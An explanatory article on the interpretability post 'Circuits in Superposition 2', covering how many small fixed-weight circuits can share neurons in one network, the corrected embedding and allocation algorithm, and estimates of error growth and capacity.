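# "Circuits in Superposition 2" by Linda Linsefors and Lucius Bushnaq: running many small circuits in one neural network

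## The problem and the first attempt at solving it

*Circuits in Superposition 2*, by Linda Linsefors and Lucius Bushnaq, describes how one neural network can run many small networks at once, more than would fit if each had its own neurons. It was posted on 30 June 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety research first appears. The post belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms a trained network runs. It corrects *Circuits in Superposition*, a sketch that Bushnaq and Jake Mendel posted in October 2024 while working at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Both posts choose the network's weights by design, which does not show whether training would produce similar weights.

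### How features share neurons

The neural networks discussed here pass a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant (its bias) and applies an activation function. The activation function is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. For example, a neuron with weights 1 and 1 and bias −1, whose two inputs are each 0 or 1, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes a logical AND. The outputs of a layer's neurons are called its activations, and the activations of a layer with D neurons make up a point in a D-dimensional space.

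A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give a left-facing curve and a dog's snout as examples from image classifiers. In the simplest arrangement, each feature has its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues use a more general one, in which each feature has a direction in the space of activations. The activations are the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's value. A layer of D neurons can have at most D directions at right angles to one another, so the direction of any further feature must overlap with at least one of them.

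Suppose a layer has two activations, and feature A has the direction (1, 0) and feature B the direction (0.6, 0.8). When A is present with value 1 and B is absent, the activations are (1, 0). A later neuron that reads B weights the two activations by 0.6 and 0.8, so it reads 0.6 even though B is absent. This false reading is called interference, and its size is the overlap (the dot product) of the two directions.

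A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so some overlap is unavoidable with a third feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, which gives every pair an overlap of −0.5. If one feature is active with value 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU on the readout sets the two negative readings to zero, so recovery is exact. If two features are active with value 1, each reads as 0.5. If all three are, the directions cancel and the activations are the same as for an empty input.

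How well this arrangement works therefore depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three features is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 0.03 per cent of inputs, which is a small drawback for an extra feature. Researchers call rarely active features "sparse". *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the favourable regime as one with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features.

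Superposition means storing more features in a layer than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When they were rarely active, it represented more of them in overlapping directions. The data were synthetic, and the researchers thought it very unclear how much carries over to real networks. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features also doesn't prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two perpendicular feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions still don't overlap.

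### From storing to computing

In the toy model above, the network packs the features into a narrow layer and immediately unpacks them into a wide one. A deep network can rarely do this, because its next layer is about as narrow as the last. It has to operate on the features while they still overlap and produce results that also overlap, in a form the following layer can use. Linsefors and Bushnaq use the term "computation in superposition" only when a network stores features in superposition and, across several layers, performs more computations on them than it has neurons.

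*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) uses a broader definition of computation in superposition, which covers any network that implements more nonlinear functions of sparse inputs than it has nonlinearities. One layer is enough to meet this definition. The number of layers matters because a leak that does little harm at a final readout becomes, in the middle of a network, part of the next layer's input, where errors can compound. Storage is also better understood than computation, which *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) still describes as not well understood.

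Interpretability researchers care about the answer because it bears on how many separate mechanisms a model can contain. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and each mechanism needs 10 of its own, the layer can hold at most 100 mechanisms, and a researcher could find them by going through the neurons. If mechanisms can share neurons, there may be many more, and a single neuron may be part of dozens of them. *Compressed Computation* (2025) argues that without a theory of how this sharing works, the circuits in a network can look hopelessly mixed together.

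### The task

Linsefors and Bushnaq turn this into the problem of embedding a set of small networks with fixed weights, here called small circuits, in one large network. The letters below recur throughout, with values for this section's running example.

| Letter | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T | number of small circuits | 400 |
| d | neurons per layer in each small circuit | 10 |
| D | neurons per layer in the large network | 1,000 |
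| L | number of layers, the same for the circuits and the large network | any |
| z | largest number of circuits active on one forward pass | 3 |

A forward pass is one run of the network on one input, and a circuit is active on that pass if it receives a non-zero input. At each layer l, circuit t computes aₜˡ = ReLU(wₜˡ aₜˡ⁻¹), where aₜˡ contains its d activations and wₜˡ is its d-by-d weight matrix. The large network computes Aˡ = ReLU(Wˡ Aˡ⁻¹), with D activations and a D-by-D weight matrix. The builder may choose every Wˡ and how to write the circuits' inputs into the large network at the start. The construction succeeds if a weighted sum of the final activations gives the output of any circuit, up to a small error, whenever at most z circuits are active.

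The problem is worth posing under two conditions. First, D is smaller than Td, since otherwise each circuit could have its own neurons. In the example, the circuits would need 4,000 neurons in total, and the large network has 1,000. Second, z is much smaller than both T and D/d, the number of circuits that would fit without sharing neurons.

The three active circuits in the example need only 30 neurons between them, so the network has enough neurons to run them. But the builder must fix the weights before any input arrives, and the same weights must work for all of the about 10.6 million ways to pick 3 circuits out of 400. The weights of the 397 idle circuits stay in place during the pass and can act on any signal that reaches them.

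### The October 2024 construction

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues had shown that a network can compute more logic gates than it has neurons. Bushnaq and Mendel wanted to replace the gates with arbitrary small networks. They required only that each small network tolerate some noise, so that a small random disturbance at its neurons would not change its later activations by much.

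Their networks are residual networks, like language models. A residual network carries a list of numbers, called the residual stream, through all its layers. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something with its neurons, and adds the result back. The stream and the layers of neurons can have different widths, and the post treats them separately, but we lose little by assuming the two widths are equal, with width d in a small circuit and D in the large network.

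The construction first assigns each circuit d perpendicular directions in the large stream, chosen at random. Directions that belong to different circuits are then nearly perpendicular, with a typical overlap of 1/√D, or about 0.03 in the example. To run a layer, the large network projects the stream onto each circuit's directions and applies that circuit's input weights. The projection recovers the circuit's own activations plus a leak from every other active circuit, which Bushnaq and Mendel call read-in interference. The leak from one active circuit is about √(d/D) of that circuit's strength, or a tenth in the example.

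Next, the network must pass the results to neurons, but it has fewer large neurons than there are small ones in the circuits. If each small neuron were assigned to only one large neuron, two circuits that shared a large neuron could not be active together, because that neuron would receive conflicting inputs and misfire. Bushnaq and Mendel therefore copy each small neuron to many large ones. For every circuit, they randomly divide the large neurons into D/d groups of d and connect the circuit to each group with a probability chosen so that it ends up with about log D groups. In the example, that is roughly 7 groups out of 100. Each large neuron then serves about 28 circuits, compared with 4 if each small neuron had a single copy. But the network can now recover a small neuron's value by averaging its 7 copies, and a misfire in one copy shifts the average by only a seventh of the misfire.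 The average is badly wrong only if a sizeable share of the copies misfire together, and the chance of that approaches zero as the network grows wider, as long as few circuits are active. The network then applies the circuit's output weights to the averages and adds the result to the stream along the circuit's own directions.

Linsefors and Bushnaq calculate that read-in interference limits how many circuits fit. If each small circuit has n parameters (weights), the large network needs on the order of z × T × n parameters, up to logarithmic factors. Since a layer of width D has about D² weights and a layer of width d has about d², the network can hold roughly D²/(z d²) circuits, compared with D/d if each circuit has its own neurons. Capacity therefore scales with the number of parameters rather than the number of neurons. In the example, this gives about 3,300 circuits instead of 100. This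 comparison overstates the gain, because the result holds in the limit of very large networks. At a width of 1,000, the neglected logarithm alone would cut 3,300 to fewer than 500, before accounting for any constant factors.

There is also an argument that no construction could do much better. Each operation takes some minimum number of bits to specify, and those bits can only be stored in the network's parameters. So although a network can have more features than dimensions, it cannot have more distinct operations than parameters. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, reach a similar conclusion by proof, finding that the number of parameters is a good estimator of how many features a network computes.

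Bushnaq and Mendel also drew some very tentative implications for real networks. The large network's parameters are a sum of contributions, one from each circuit, which suggested that a suitable method might separate the circuits. Apollo Research was trying one at the time. A circuit's steps may be spread over many of the large network's layers, so someone who inspects a single layer may find half-finished results that make little sense. A circuit also doesn't have to use one-dimensional features within its own subspace. Bushnaq and Mendel did not know whether real data are sparse in the right way for training to favour such circuits, and they expected real networks to differ from their design, which they chose to make the proof easier.

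### The fault and the correction

In their 2024 argument, Bushnaq and Mendel go layer by layer. They assume that the stream holds the right activations plus a small error, and try to show that the same is true one layer later. Their equations include the inherited error, but they estimate only the size of the interference that the current layer adds. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, an earlier post on logic gates that Mendel co-wrote, had warned that errors in stacked layers would probably spread and become unmanageable without some way to control the interference, and had left that problem open.

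Linsefors worked through the calculation and reported in a comment under the 2024 post that she got the same noise as in the post for one layer, but that the noise grew too much from layer to layer. She added that Bushnaq had suggested a different embedding (a different way of laying out the circuits in the large network), which seemed to work. They wrote it up as the 2025 post.

According to a notice added to the top of the old post on 12 August 2025, some of the mathematics was wrong but the high-level conclusions largely stand. This is fair for the claim about parameter count, since the argument from bits never relied on the faulty step, and Linsefors and Bushnaq reach the same scaling by another route. But the demonstration that a network of several layers can get near that limit, which was the new part of the 2024 post, does not hold.

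The 2025 version drops the residual stream. Both the circuits and the large network are plain multilayer perceptrons, in which each layer's output replaces the last, as in the two formulas above. A structured embedding replaces the random directions and random groups, and sets a strict limit on how many neurons any two circuits can share. Many of the logarithmic factors disappear. Linsefors also coded a small instance by hand to check the mathematics. Linsefors and Bushnaq say that the results extend to residual networks, but only with a different embedding from the 2024 one, which would not keep the errors small enough there either. Bushnaq and Mendel had thought that nothing prevented some circuits from taking the outputs of others as inputs, but Linsefors and Bushnaq caution that their count of how many circuits fit may not carry over directly to circuits that interact.

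## How to build the large network

As in the 2024 construction, each neuron of a small circuit has several copies in the large network, and the average of those copies gives the neuron's value. Linsefors and Bushnaq call the number of copies, S, the embedding redundancy. Most of the design work in their version is choosing which circuits share neurons.

### Four assumptions about the circuits

Linsefors and Bushnaq assume the following:

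- Few circuits are active. The task already requires this, with z far below D/d.
- Inactive circuits tolerate small noise. Active circuits leak into idle ones through shared neurons, so the large network will often read a small non-zero value where an idle circuit should have zero. The assumption is that a small error of this kind in one layer has no effect on the idle circuit's activations in the next.
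- The activations of an inactive circuit are all zero. Only the active circuits then put any signal into the network, and the leaks come from z circuits rather than from all T.
- The weights of different circuits in the same layer are uncorrelated. Leaks from different circuits then partly cancel. A hundred leaks of size 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but a hundred with the same sign add up to 1.

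The assumptions about zero activations and uncorrelated weights are for convenience, and Linsefors and Bushnaq say that a similar but more complicated construction works without them. Noise tolerance is essential, but they say that two extra neurons per layer can provide it to a circuit that lacks it.

"Circuits in Superposition 2" points out a gap here in a footnote. A circuit can tolerate noise and also have zero activations when idle only if its neurons have a negative bias, but the formulas in the post have no bias term. For example, if a neuron in an idle circuit has an input weight of 2 and a leak changes its input from 0 to 0.1, the neuron outputs 0.2 without a bias. With a bias of −0.5, its weighted sum is −0.3 and the ReLU outputs zero, as it would for any leak up to 0.25. A bias is often treated as a weight on an extra neuron that always outputs 1, but an idle circuit can't contain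 such a neuron if all its activations are zero.

Taken literally, then, the formulas apply to almost no circuits. Without biases, a circuit tolerates noise only if none of its weights is positive, and such a circuit outputs only zeros after the first layer. The authors say the problem can be fixed without changing the general result, and they added biases when they later built a network by hand.

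### From small weights to large ones

To derive the large network's weights, start with the exact activations aₜˡ⁻¹ of every circuit t in layer l−1. The next layer of circuit t needs d weighted sums, wₜˡ aₜˡ⁻¹. The embedding matrix Eₜˡ, with D rows and d columns, writes these sums into the large network. Each of its columns contains S ones and is otherwise zero, so each weighted sum goes to S large neurons. Adding the contributions of all circuits and applying the ReLU gives

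Aˡ = ReLU(Σₜ Eₜˡ wₜˡ aₜˡ⁻¹).

But the large network doesn't contain the exact activations. It contains only its own activations Aˡ⁻¹, and it has to estimate each circuit's activations from them. The unembedding matrix Uₜˡ⁻¹ does this by averaging the S copies of each small neuron. It is the transpose of the embedding matrix for the same layer, divided by S. Putting the estimate Uₜˡ⁻¹ Aˡ⁻¹ in place of aₜˡ⁻¹, and comparing the result with Aˡ = ReLU(Wˡ Aˡ⁻¹), gives the weights:

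Wˡ = Σₜ Eₜˡ wₜˡ Uₜˡ⁻¹ for l ≥ 2.

The factors in each term, taken from right to left, read circuit t out of the previous layer, apply the circuit's weights and write the results into the current layer. At the end, Uₜᴸ Aᴸ gives the circuit's output.

If the large network held only one circuit, all S copies of a neuron would receive the same weighted sum, and their average would be exactly the correct activation. When circuits share neurons, the average is only approximate. Suppose S is 3 and a small neuron's weighted sum is 0.9. If another active circuit uses one of the three copies and adds 0.6 to its sum, the copies are 0.9, 0.9 and 1.5. Their average is 1.1, so the error is 0.2, a third of what the other circuit added. If the other circuit adds −1.2 instead, the shared copy's sum is −0.3, which the ReLU turns into zero. The average is then 0.6, an error of −0.3.

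The formula doesn't cover the first layer, which has no earlier layer of copies to read from. It doesn't need to, because the builder decides how the inputs enter the network. Linsefors and Bushnaq apply each circuit's first weight matrix in advance and write the results directly where the first layer needs them:

A⁰ = Σₜ Eₜ¹ wₜ¹ aₜ⁰, with W¹ = I.

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, so the first layer only has to apply the ReLU. Circuits that share neurons still interfere with one another when the next layer reads the results, but the first layer's input contains no errors. Linsefors and Bushnaq concede that this may look like cheating, but reply that a trained network could do the same. Later layers can't use this trick because they have to work with the previous layer's output.

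### Rules for sharing neurons

The embedding has to meet four requirements:

- Neurons of the same circuit never share a large neuron. They are often active together, so interference between them would be frequent.
- Two neurons from different circuits share at most one large neuron. This puts a hard limit on the leak from one circuit to another.
- The embedding matrices have no negative entries. A negative entry would flip the sign of a weighted sum before it reached the ReLU, which would then erase values it should keep and keep values it should erase.
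- Every large neuron serves about the same number of circuits. Otherwise some neurons are crowded while others go to waste.

*Circuits in Superposition* placed its copies at random, which doesn't limit how much two circuits can overlap. If 557 circuits each drew 6 neurons at random from a set of 250, about 1,100 of the roughly 155,000 pairs of circuits would share two or more neurons. Careful placement also lowered the loss of a one-layer network in *Compressed computation under L4 loss is likely computation in superposition*, where hand-designed codes with even neuron use and reduced overlap did better than random ones.

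### The allocation algorithm

The algorithm first splits the D neurons of a layer into d blocks of D/d neurons. The network that Linsefors and Bushnaq later coded has D = 1,000, d = 4 and S = 6, so each layer has four blocks of 250. The first block holds the copies of every circuit's first neuron, the second block holds the copies of every circuit's second neuron, and so on, which keeps neurons of the same circuit apart. A circuit takes the same six positions in every block, so the algorithm only has to choose positions within one block.

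These six positions are equally spaced. With a spacing of 7, the first circuit takes positions 0, 7, 14, 21, 28 and 35, and the next takes 42, 49 and so on up to 77. When no further run of six fits in the block, the algorithm starts again from position 1, then from position 2, and so on up to position 6. It then moves on to another spacing.

Some spacings would let two circuits share more than one position. For example, circuits with spacings 2 and 3 that both start at 0 share positions 0 and 6. The algorithm therefore allows only spacings of the form p × Sⁿ, where n is zero or a positive whole number and p has no prime factor less than or equal to S (p can be 1). The spacing must also be small enough for six positions to fit in the block.

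The proof that two circuits then share at most one position is short. If they have the same spacing, they share none, because the algorithm never uses a position twice for one spacing. Now suppose that they have different spacings, p × Sⁿ and q × Sᵐ, and share two positions. The distance between those positions is i steps of one spacing and j steps of the other, where i and j are between 1 and S − 1. So

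i × p × Sⁿ = j × q × Sᵐ.

All prime factors of p and q are larger than S, while i, j and S have no prime factors larger than S. Since a number has only one prime factorisation, p must equal q, which leaves i × Sⁿ = j × Sᵐ. If n equals m, the two spacings are the same, contrary to the assumption. If n is larger than m, then j is i multiplied by at least one factor of S, so j is at least S, which is impossible because j is at most S − 1. The same argument rules out m larger than n.

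For blocks of 250 and S = 6, the rule permits 17 spacings. The table gives the number of circuits that each can hold.

| Spacing | Circuits | Spacing | Circuits | Spacing | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 19 | 38 | 41 | 41 |
| 6 | 40 | 23 | 23 | 42 | 40 |
| 7 | 40 | 29 | 29 | 43 | 35 |
| 11 | 33 | 31 | 31 | 47 | 15 |
| 13 | 39 | 36 | 36 | 49 | 5 |
| 17 | 34 | 37 | 37 | | |

With a spacing of 1, the block holds 41 runs of six, with four positions left over. With a spacing of 49, a run covers nearly the whole block and has only five possible starting points. The total is 557, the number of circuits "Circuits in Superposition 2" reports, compared with 250 if each circuit had its own neurons. Linsefors first thought that the spacings had to be prime, until Stefan Heimersheim pointed out that other numbers also work. Using only the prime spacings in the table would give a total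 of 395.

The neurons are not used quite evenly. The average large neuron serves about 13 circuits, but the runs start from the beginning of the block, so the first neuron serves 17 and the last only 6. Linsefors and Bushnaq treat the use as even in their calculations, which they regard as close enough. They rejected a variant that fits in more circuits because it would spread them less evenly.

### How close this comes to the limit

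A counting argument gives an upper limit on the number of circuits. Two circuits may not share two positions, so each pair of positions in a block can belong to only one circuit. A block has (D/d)(D/d − 1) ordered pairs, and each circuit uses up S(S − 1) of them. Therefore

T ≤ (D/d)(D/d − 1) / (S(S − 1)),

which is 250 × 249 / 30 = 2,075 in the example. Linsefors first got this bound and its proof from ChatGPT. The proof doesn't provide an arrangement that reaches the bound, and the authors invite readers to find a better one than theirs, which gets about 27 per cent of the way.

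A standard construction from finite geometry gets much closer. It arranges 246 of the 250 positions in a grid with columns numbered 0 to 5 and rows numbered 0 to 40. Each pair of whole numbers a and b from 0 to 40 defines one circuit, which uses one position in each column. In column x, the row number of that position is the remainder when ax + b is divided by 41. Each circuit is therefore a line on the grid, and because 41 is prime, two different lines share at most one position. This gives 41² = 1,681 circuits, and exactly 41 of them use each position on the grid.

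Every extra circuit adds noise, so a network with room for more circuits may not run them all reliably. But a better arrangement can also make room for more copies of the same circuits. Eight columns of 29 have room for 841 circuits with 8 copies each, whereas the paper's algorithm can place only 557 with 6 copies each.

### How much circuits overlap

The size of the leaks depends on how often two circuits share neurons. Within a block, each of one circuit's S positions belongs to a given other circuit with probability S/(D/d), or Sd/D, so the expected number of shared positions is S²d/D. Since two circuits share either one position or none, this is also the probability that they share one. In the example, that probability is 0.144, so each circuit shares neurons with about 80 of the other 556.

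When two circuits do share a position, they share it in every block. If one of them writes the values v into the large network, averaging over S copies gives the other a leak of v/S, before the ReLU acts on it. This is the largest leak that one circuit can cause in another, a sixth of the signal in the example. The mean squared leak is the probability of sharing times the square of the leak:

(S²d/D) × |v|²/S² = (d/D)|v|².

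Increasing the redundancy S protects against the worst cases but does not reduce the typical error, because S cancels out. With one copy of each neuron, a circuit has a 1 in 250 chance of receiving another circuit's full signal. With six copies, it has about a 1 in 7 chance of receiving a sixth of the signal. The mean square is 0.004 in both cases, so the typical leak, which is its square root, is about 0.06.

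The embedding matrices have no negative entries, so a leak also has the same sign as the signal it comes from. The layout does not make leaks cancel, and the calculation relies entirely on the circuits having uncorrelated weights. The circuits that Linsefors and Bushnaq later built by hand did not meet this condition.

### Reshuffling at every layer

Linsefors and Bushnaq noticed only when they wrote the code that the construction needs one more step. At each layer, they randomly reassign the sets of positions to the circuits, so that a circuit shares neurons with different circuits from one layer to the next.

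Reshuffling the layout between layers reduces the noise that returns to an active circuit. An active circuit leaks signal into the roughly 80 circuits that share neurons with it. In the next layer, those circuits' weights act on the leaked signal, and the result can reach the active circuit again through shared neurons. If the layout stayed the same, all 80 could return noise this way. After a reshuffle, only about 12 of them still share a neuron with the active circuit. The sum of uncorrelated contributions grows with the square root of their number, so the returning noise would be about 2.6 times as large without the reshuffle.

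Reshuffling requires no extra neurons or layers. The weight matrix Wˡ already reads each circuit with the previous layer's U and writes it with the current layer's E, so it can move the circuit to new positions in the same step.

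## How large the errors are and how many circuits fit

A circuit works in the large network only if the noise it picks up from other circuits stays well below its own signal. Linsefors and Bushnaq estimate this noise with order-of-magnitude formulas that leave out constant factors. The numbers below come from applying these formulas to the network they later coded (D = 1,000, d = 4, T = 557 and S = 6), with every missing constant set to 1. This assumes that each active circuit has a signal of size 1, which its weights neither strengthen nor weaken. One circuit is active unless stated otherwise.

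### Three sources of error

The error of circuit t is the large network's read-out of it minus its true activations:

εₜˡ = Uₜˡ Aˡ − aₜˡ.

Each layer therefore works with aᵤ + εᵤ instead of aᵤ for every circuit u, and its own error is

εₜˡ = Uₜˡ ReLU(Σᵤ Eᵤˡ wᵤˡ (aᵤˡ⁻¹ + εᵤˡ⁻¹)) − ReLU(wₜˡ aₜˡ⁻¹).

To split this up, Linsefors and Bushnaq replace the ReLU with a matrix R that multiplies a neuron's weighted sum by 1 if the neuron is on and by 0 if it is off. Rₜ is the matrix that would apply if circuit t were alone in the network. Without the layer numbers, the error is the sum of three terms:

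- Embedding overlap error, Uₜ R Σᵤ≠ₜ Eᵤ wᵤ aᵤ. This is correct signal from other circuits that reaches circuit t through shared neurons.
- Propagation error, Uₜ R Σᵤ Eᵤ wᵤ εᵤ. This comes from errors in the previous layer, after the circuits' weights have acted on them.
- ReLU activation error, Uₜ (R − Rₜ) Eₜ wₜ aₜ. This arises when interference turns a neuron on or off that would otherwise have been in the opposite state.

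The ReLU activation error can be ignored because the estimates of the other two errors already cover it. Suppose a neuron's correct weighted sum is −0.3 and interference adds 0.5. The neuron outputs 0.2 instead of 0, an error of 0.2, but the estimates already include the full 0.5. A ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so leaving out this term can't make the total estimate too low.

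Given the layout's overlap statistics, each active circuit adds about d/D to the mean squared embedding overlap error of every other circuit. An idle circuit receives leaks from all z active circuits, so its typical error is √(zd/D), or 0.063 in the example. An active circuit receives leaks only from the other z − 1, so its typical error is √((z−1)d/D), which is zero when no other circuit is active.

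### Why noise compounds

The propagation error is more dangerous because it involves all T circuits. When a leak reaches an idle circuit, the circuit's weights still act on it and write the result to neurons that other circuits use.

If nothing stopped this, each circuit would receive noise from all the others. Each would contribute noise with a mean square of d/D, so T circuits together would multiply the previous layer's error by about √(Td/D). This factor is always greater than 1 because Td is larger than D, and in the example it is 1.49. An idle error of 0.063 at layer 1 would then be as large as the signal by layer 8. With ten times as many circuits in the same layer, the factor would be 4.7 and the error would exceed the signal at layer 3.

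### How idle neurons block it

The flat part of the ReLU prevents this by suppressing noise. A large neuron that serves only idle circuits receives nothing but errors, because those circuits' true activations are zero. By assumption, a small error leaves an idle circuit's neurons at zero, so each circuit's weighted sum must be zero or negative. The large neuron adds about 13 such sums, so the total is also zero or negative and the neuron stays off.

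This argument needs more care when the network has biases. In *Rotations in superposition*, the December 2025 post that describes the coded network, each large neuron has a single bias, however many circuits it is used by. That bias has to outweigh the combined errors of all 13 circuits. When one circuit is active, about two of the 13 each receive a sixth of its signal. Their combined effect is typically 0.23 of what an active circuit would send to the neuron, well above the 0.063 error in an average idle circuit. If the bias is too weak, neurons that should be off turn on and let through more noise.

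As long as suppression works, noise can pass only through neurons that serve an active circuit. These have to stay open, since anything that blocked the noise would block the signal too. One active circuit uses 24 of the 1,000 neurons. Linsefors and Bushnaq arrive at the following sizes for the error at layer l:

- active circuit: √((z−1)d/D) + (its own error at layer l−1) + √(Td/D) × (idle error at layer l−1)
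- idle circuit: √(zd/D) + √(zd/D) × (active error at layer l−1) + √(zTd²/D²) × (idle error at layer l−1)

The terms are roughly independent, so they combine by adding their squares.

Active circuits still receive noise from idle ones at the full factor of 1.49, because all their neurons are open. But noise can pass from one idle circuit to another only at a neuron that both share with an active circuit. The formula gives a factor of 0.094 for noise between idle circuits. Counting the open neurons directly gives a larger factor of 0.23 (1.49 × √0.024), since 2.4 per cent of neurons are open. Even at 0.23, the idle error would settle only about 3 per cent above the 0.063 that comes from fresh leaks, so it does not build up.

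The same calculation shows why each circuit should use only a small part of the network. If the active circuits kept half of all neurons open, the factor between idle circuits would be about 1.06, and the noise would grow from layer to layer again.

### The errors layer by layer

At layer 1, a lone active circuit has no error. At layer 2, after the reshuffle, about 12 of the idle circuits it leaked into can return noise to it. Each received a sixth of the active circuit's signal and returns a sixth of that, or 1/36 of the original. With random signs, twelve such contributions typically add up to about 0.096, close to the 0.094 that the formula gives.

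The same happens at every later layer. Idle circuits receive fresh leaks and pass some of them back to the active circuit, which also keeps the noise it already had. Its mean squared error therefore grows by the same amount each time, and from layer 2 its typical error is

√((l−1) z T d²/D²).

| Layer | Idle, z = 1 | Active, z = 1 | Idle, z = 3 | Active, z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.110 | 0.089 |
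| 2 | 0.063 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.164 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.231 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.164 | 0.110 | 0.283 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.189 | 0.110 | 0.327 |

The table contains only the largest term at each layer. With three active circuits, the direct leaks between them are not much smaller than that term, and *Rotations in superposition* includes them in its predictions. Including them here would raise the active error at layer 5 from 0.33 to 0.38.

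By this formula, the error of a lone active circuit would reach the size of its signal at layer 113, compared with layer 8 without suppression. This holds only while suppression keeps working, and the coded network failed much sooner. A network with one layer of computation does not have this problem, because the returning noise first appears at layer 2.

The calculation also relies on an assumption that is not among the original four. Noise tolerance protects only idle circuits. If an active circuit doubled its errors at each layer while its signal stayed the same, an error of 0.01 would exceed the signal after seven layers. *Rotations in superposition* therefore also requires that active circuits not amplify errors relative to their signal, at least on average, and acknowledges that the earlier construction needed this too.

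### The worst case

Some circuits can fail on some inputs even when the average error is small. For the embedding overlap error, the worst case is an idle circuit that shares neurons with every active circuit. It can receive up to z/S of a circuit's signal, which at S = 6 is 0.17 with one active circuit and 0.5 with three. The redundancy S therefore has to be large compared with z, even though it cancels out of the average error.

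The propagation error is a sum of many small contributions, so Linsefors and Bushnaq treat it as normally distributed. The largest of n draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is about √(2 log n) σ, where log is the natural logarithm. There are C(T, z) ways to choose the active circuits, and each choice gives z active circuits that could fail, so n is z × C(T, z). Its logarithm is roughly z log T. Leaving out constants and the depth, the worst error is about

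√(z² T log(T) d²/D²).

One factor of z arises because more active circuits leak more signal, and the other because more combinations of circuits make it more likely that one of them has an unusually large error. With one active circuit, n is 557 and the worst error is about 3.6 times the typical one. The worst error is then 0.34 at layer 2 and 0.67 at layer 5. With three active circuits, n is about 86 million and the worst error is 6.0 times the typical one. At layer 2 it reaches 0.99, about as large as the signal.

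The draws are not independent, because the layout is the same for every input. Linsefors and Bushnaq acknowledge this but expect the correlations to be small when z is much smaller than T. That is true for two inputs picked at random, which rarely have an active circuit in common, but not for all pairs. For example, if two inputs share two of their three active circuits, each shared circuit gets about two thirds of its noise variance from the same sources in both.

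This doesn't matter much. For normal variables, √(2 log n) σ is an upper limit on the expected maximum whether or not they are independent, so correlations can only make the estimate too cautious. They also leave its scaling unchanged. For any given circuit, the worst of about T possible partners causes roughly √(2 log T) times the typical noise from one partner. Activating z such partners together causes z times that amount, as in the formula.

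The assumption that the noise is normally distributed is weaker. In the example, an active circuit's noise at layer 2 has only about 12 sources, which is too few to trust the far tail of the distribution. The count also treats inputs as identical if they activate the same circuits, although each circuit can receive many different input values. Both problems affect the numbers more than how they scale with network size.

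### How many circuits fit

For the worst error to stay below the signal, z² T log(T) d²/D² must be small. This gives the main result of "Circuits in Superposition 2":

T_max = Õ(D²/(z²d²)).

The tilde means the formula leaves out logarithms. For D = 1,000, d = 10 and z = 3, it gives about 1,100 circuits, compared with 3,300 under the 2024 formula, which had only one factor of z. If only the average error matters, the new limit also has only one factor of z.

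The layout's upper limit on T, about D²/(S²d²), scales the same way because S must grow in proportion to z to control the worst leaks.

The formula treats depth as fixed. The mean squared error grows with each layer, so for a given tolerance, the number of circuits falls roughly in proportion to 1/(L−1). This matters a lot in small networks. Suppose a five-layer network has D = 1,000 and d = 4, and its worst error must not exceed half the signal. With the constants still set to 1, about 335 circuits fit if one is active at a time, and fewer than 60 if three are. Giving each circuit its own neurons would fit 250 with no interference. The advantage of superposition grows with width, because the number of circuits it can fit grows almost with the square of D, while the number that fit on separate neurons grows only in proportion to D.

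### Storage is much cheaper than computation

A layer that only has to store features can hold far more of them. Linsefors had estimated how many in *Some costs of superposition*, a post from March 2024. With m features in n neurons, the noise that one active feature causes in another is about √(8 log(m)/n), and l active features cause √l times as much. Keeping this below 1 requires m to be less than exp(n/(8l)). If z circuits with d features each are active, the number of circuits whose features a layer can store is about

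(1/d) × exp(D/(8zd)).

For D = 1,000, d = 4 and z = 1, this is about 10¹³, while D²/d² is 62,500 before the logarithm reduces it. Every added circuit makes the noise worse, because its weights can pass on noise even when it is idle. An idle feature does nothing to the activations, so adding features only makes it harder to find directions with little overlap.

The gap depends heavily on how many circuits are active. With three active, the storage formula gives about 8,400 circuits and D²/(z²d²) gives about 6,900. The exponential formula gives a much larger number only when D is many times larger than 8zd.

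Linsefors calls the mathematics in the 2024 post very hand-wavy. Commenters pointed out that √(8 log(m)/n) describes the worst overlap between two features, while the typical overlap of random directions is only 1/√n. One noted that with 100 features in 100 neurons, the formula allows fewer than three to be active, although all 100 could have perpendicular directions. Linsefors replied that the worst case is probably still the right one for counting how many features fit. The post also left open how noise would compound over several layers and what resources it would take to correct it, which the 2025 calculation addresses.

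### Other limits on computation

Two earlier results on Boolean tasks, where every value is 0 or 1, also find that capacity grows as a power of the width rather than exponentially. Hänni and colleagues show that a network of width D can run a Boolean circuit with about D^1.5 gates per layer, up to logarithmic factors, if few gates are active. Errors compound in their network too, so they add a correction layer after each layer of computation. This doubles the depth but lets the network run very deep circuits. The correction works because the network can round a noisy value back towards 0 or 1. *Rotations in superposition* points out that continuous values have no such fixed points to round to. Linsefors and Bushnaq's construction handles continuous values and needs no extra layers, but its errors accumulate with depth.

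Hänni and colleagues also suggest that about D² features should be possible, which they call the information-theoretic limit. Shi and colleagues caution that this is an informal estimate, not a theorem.

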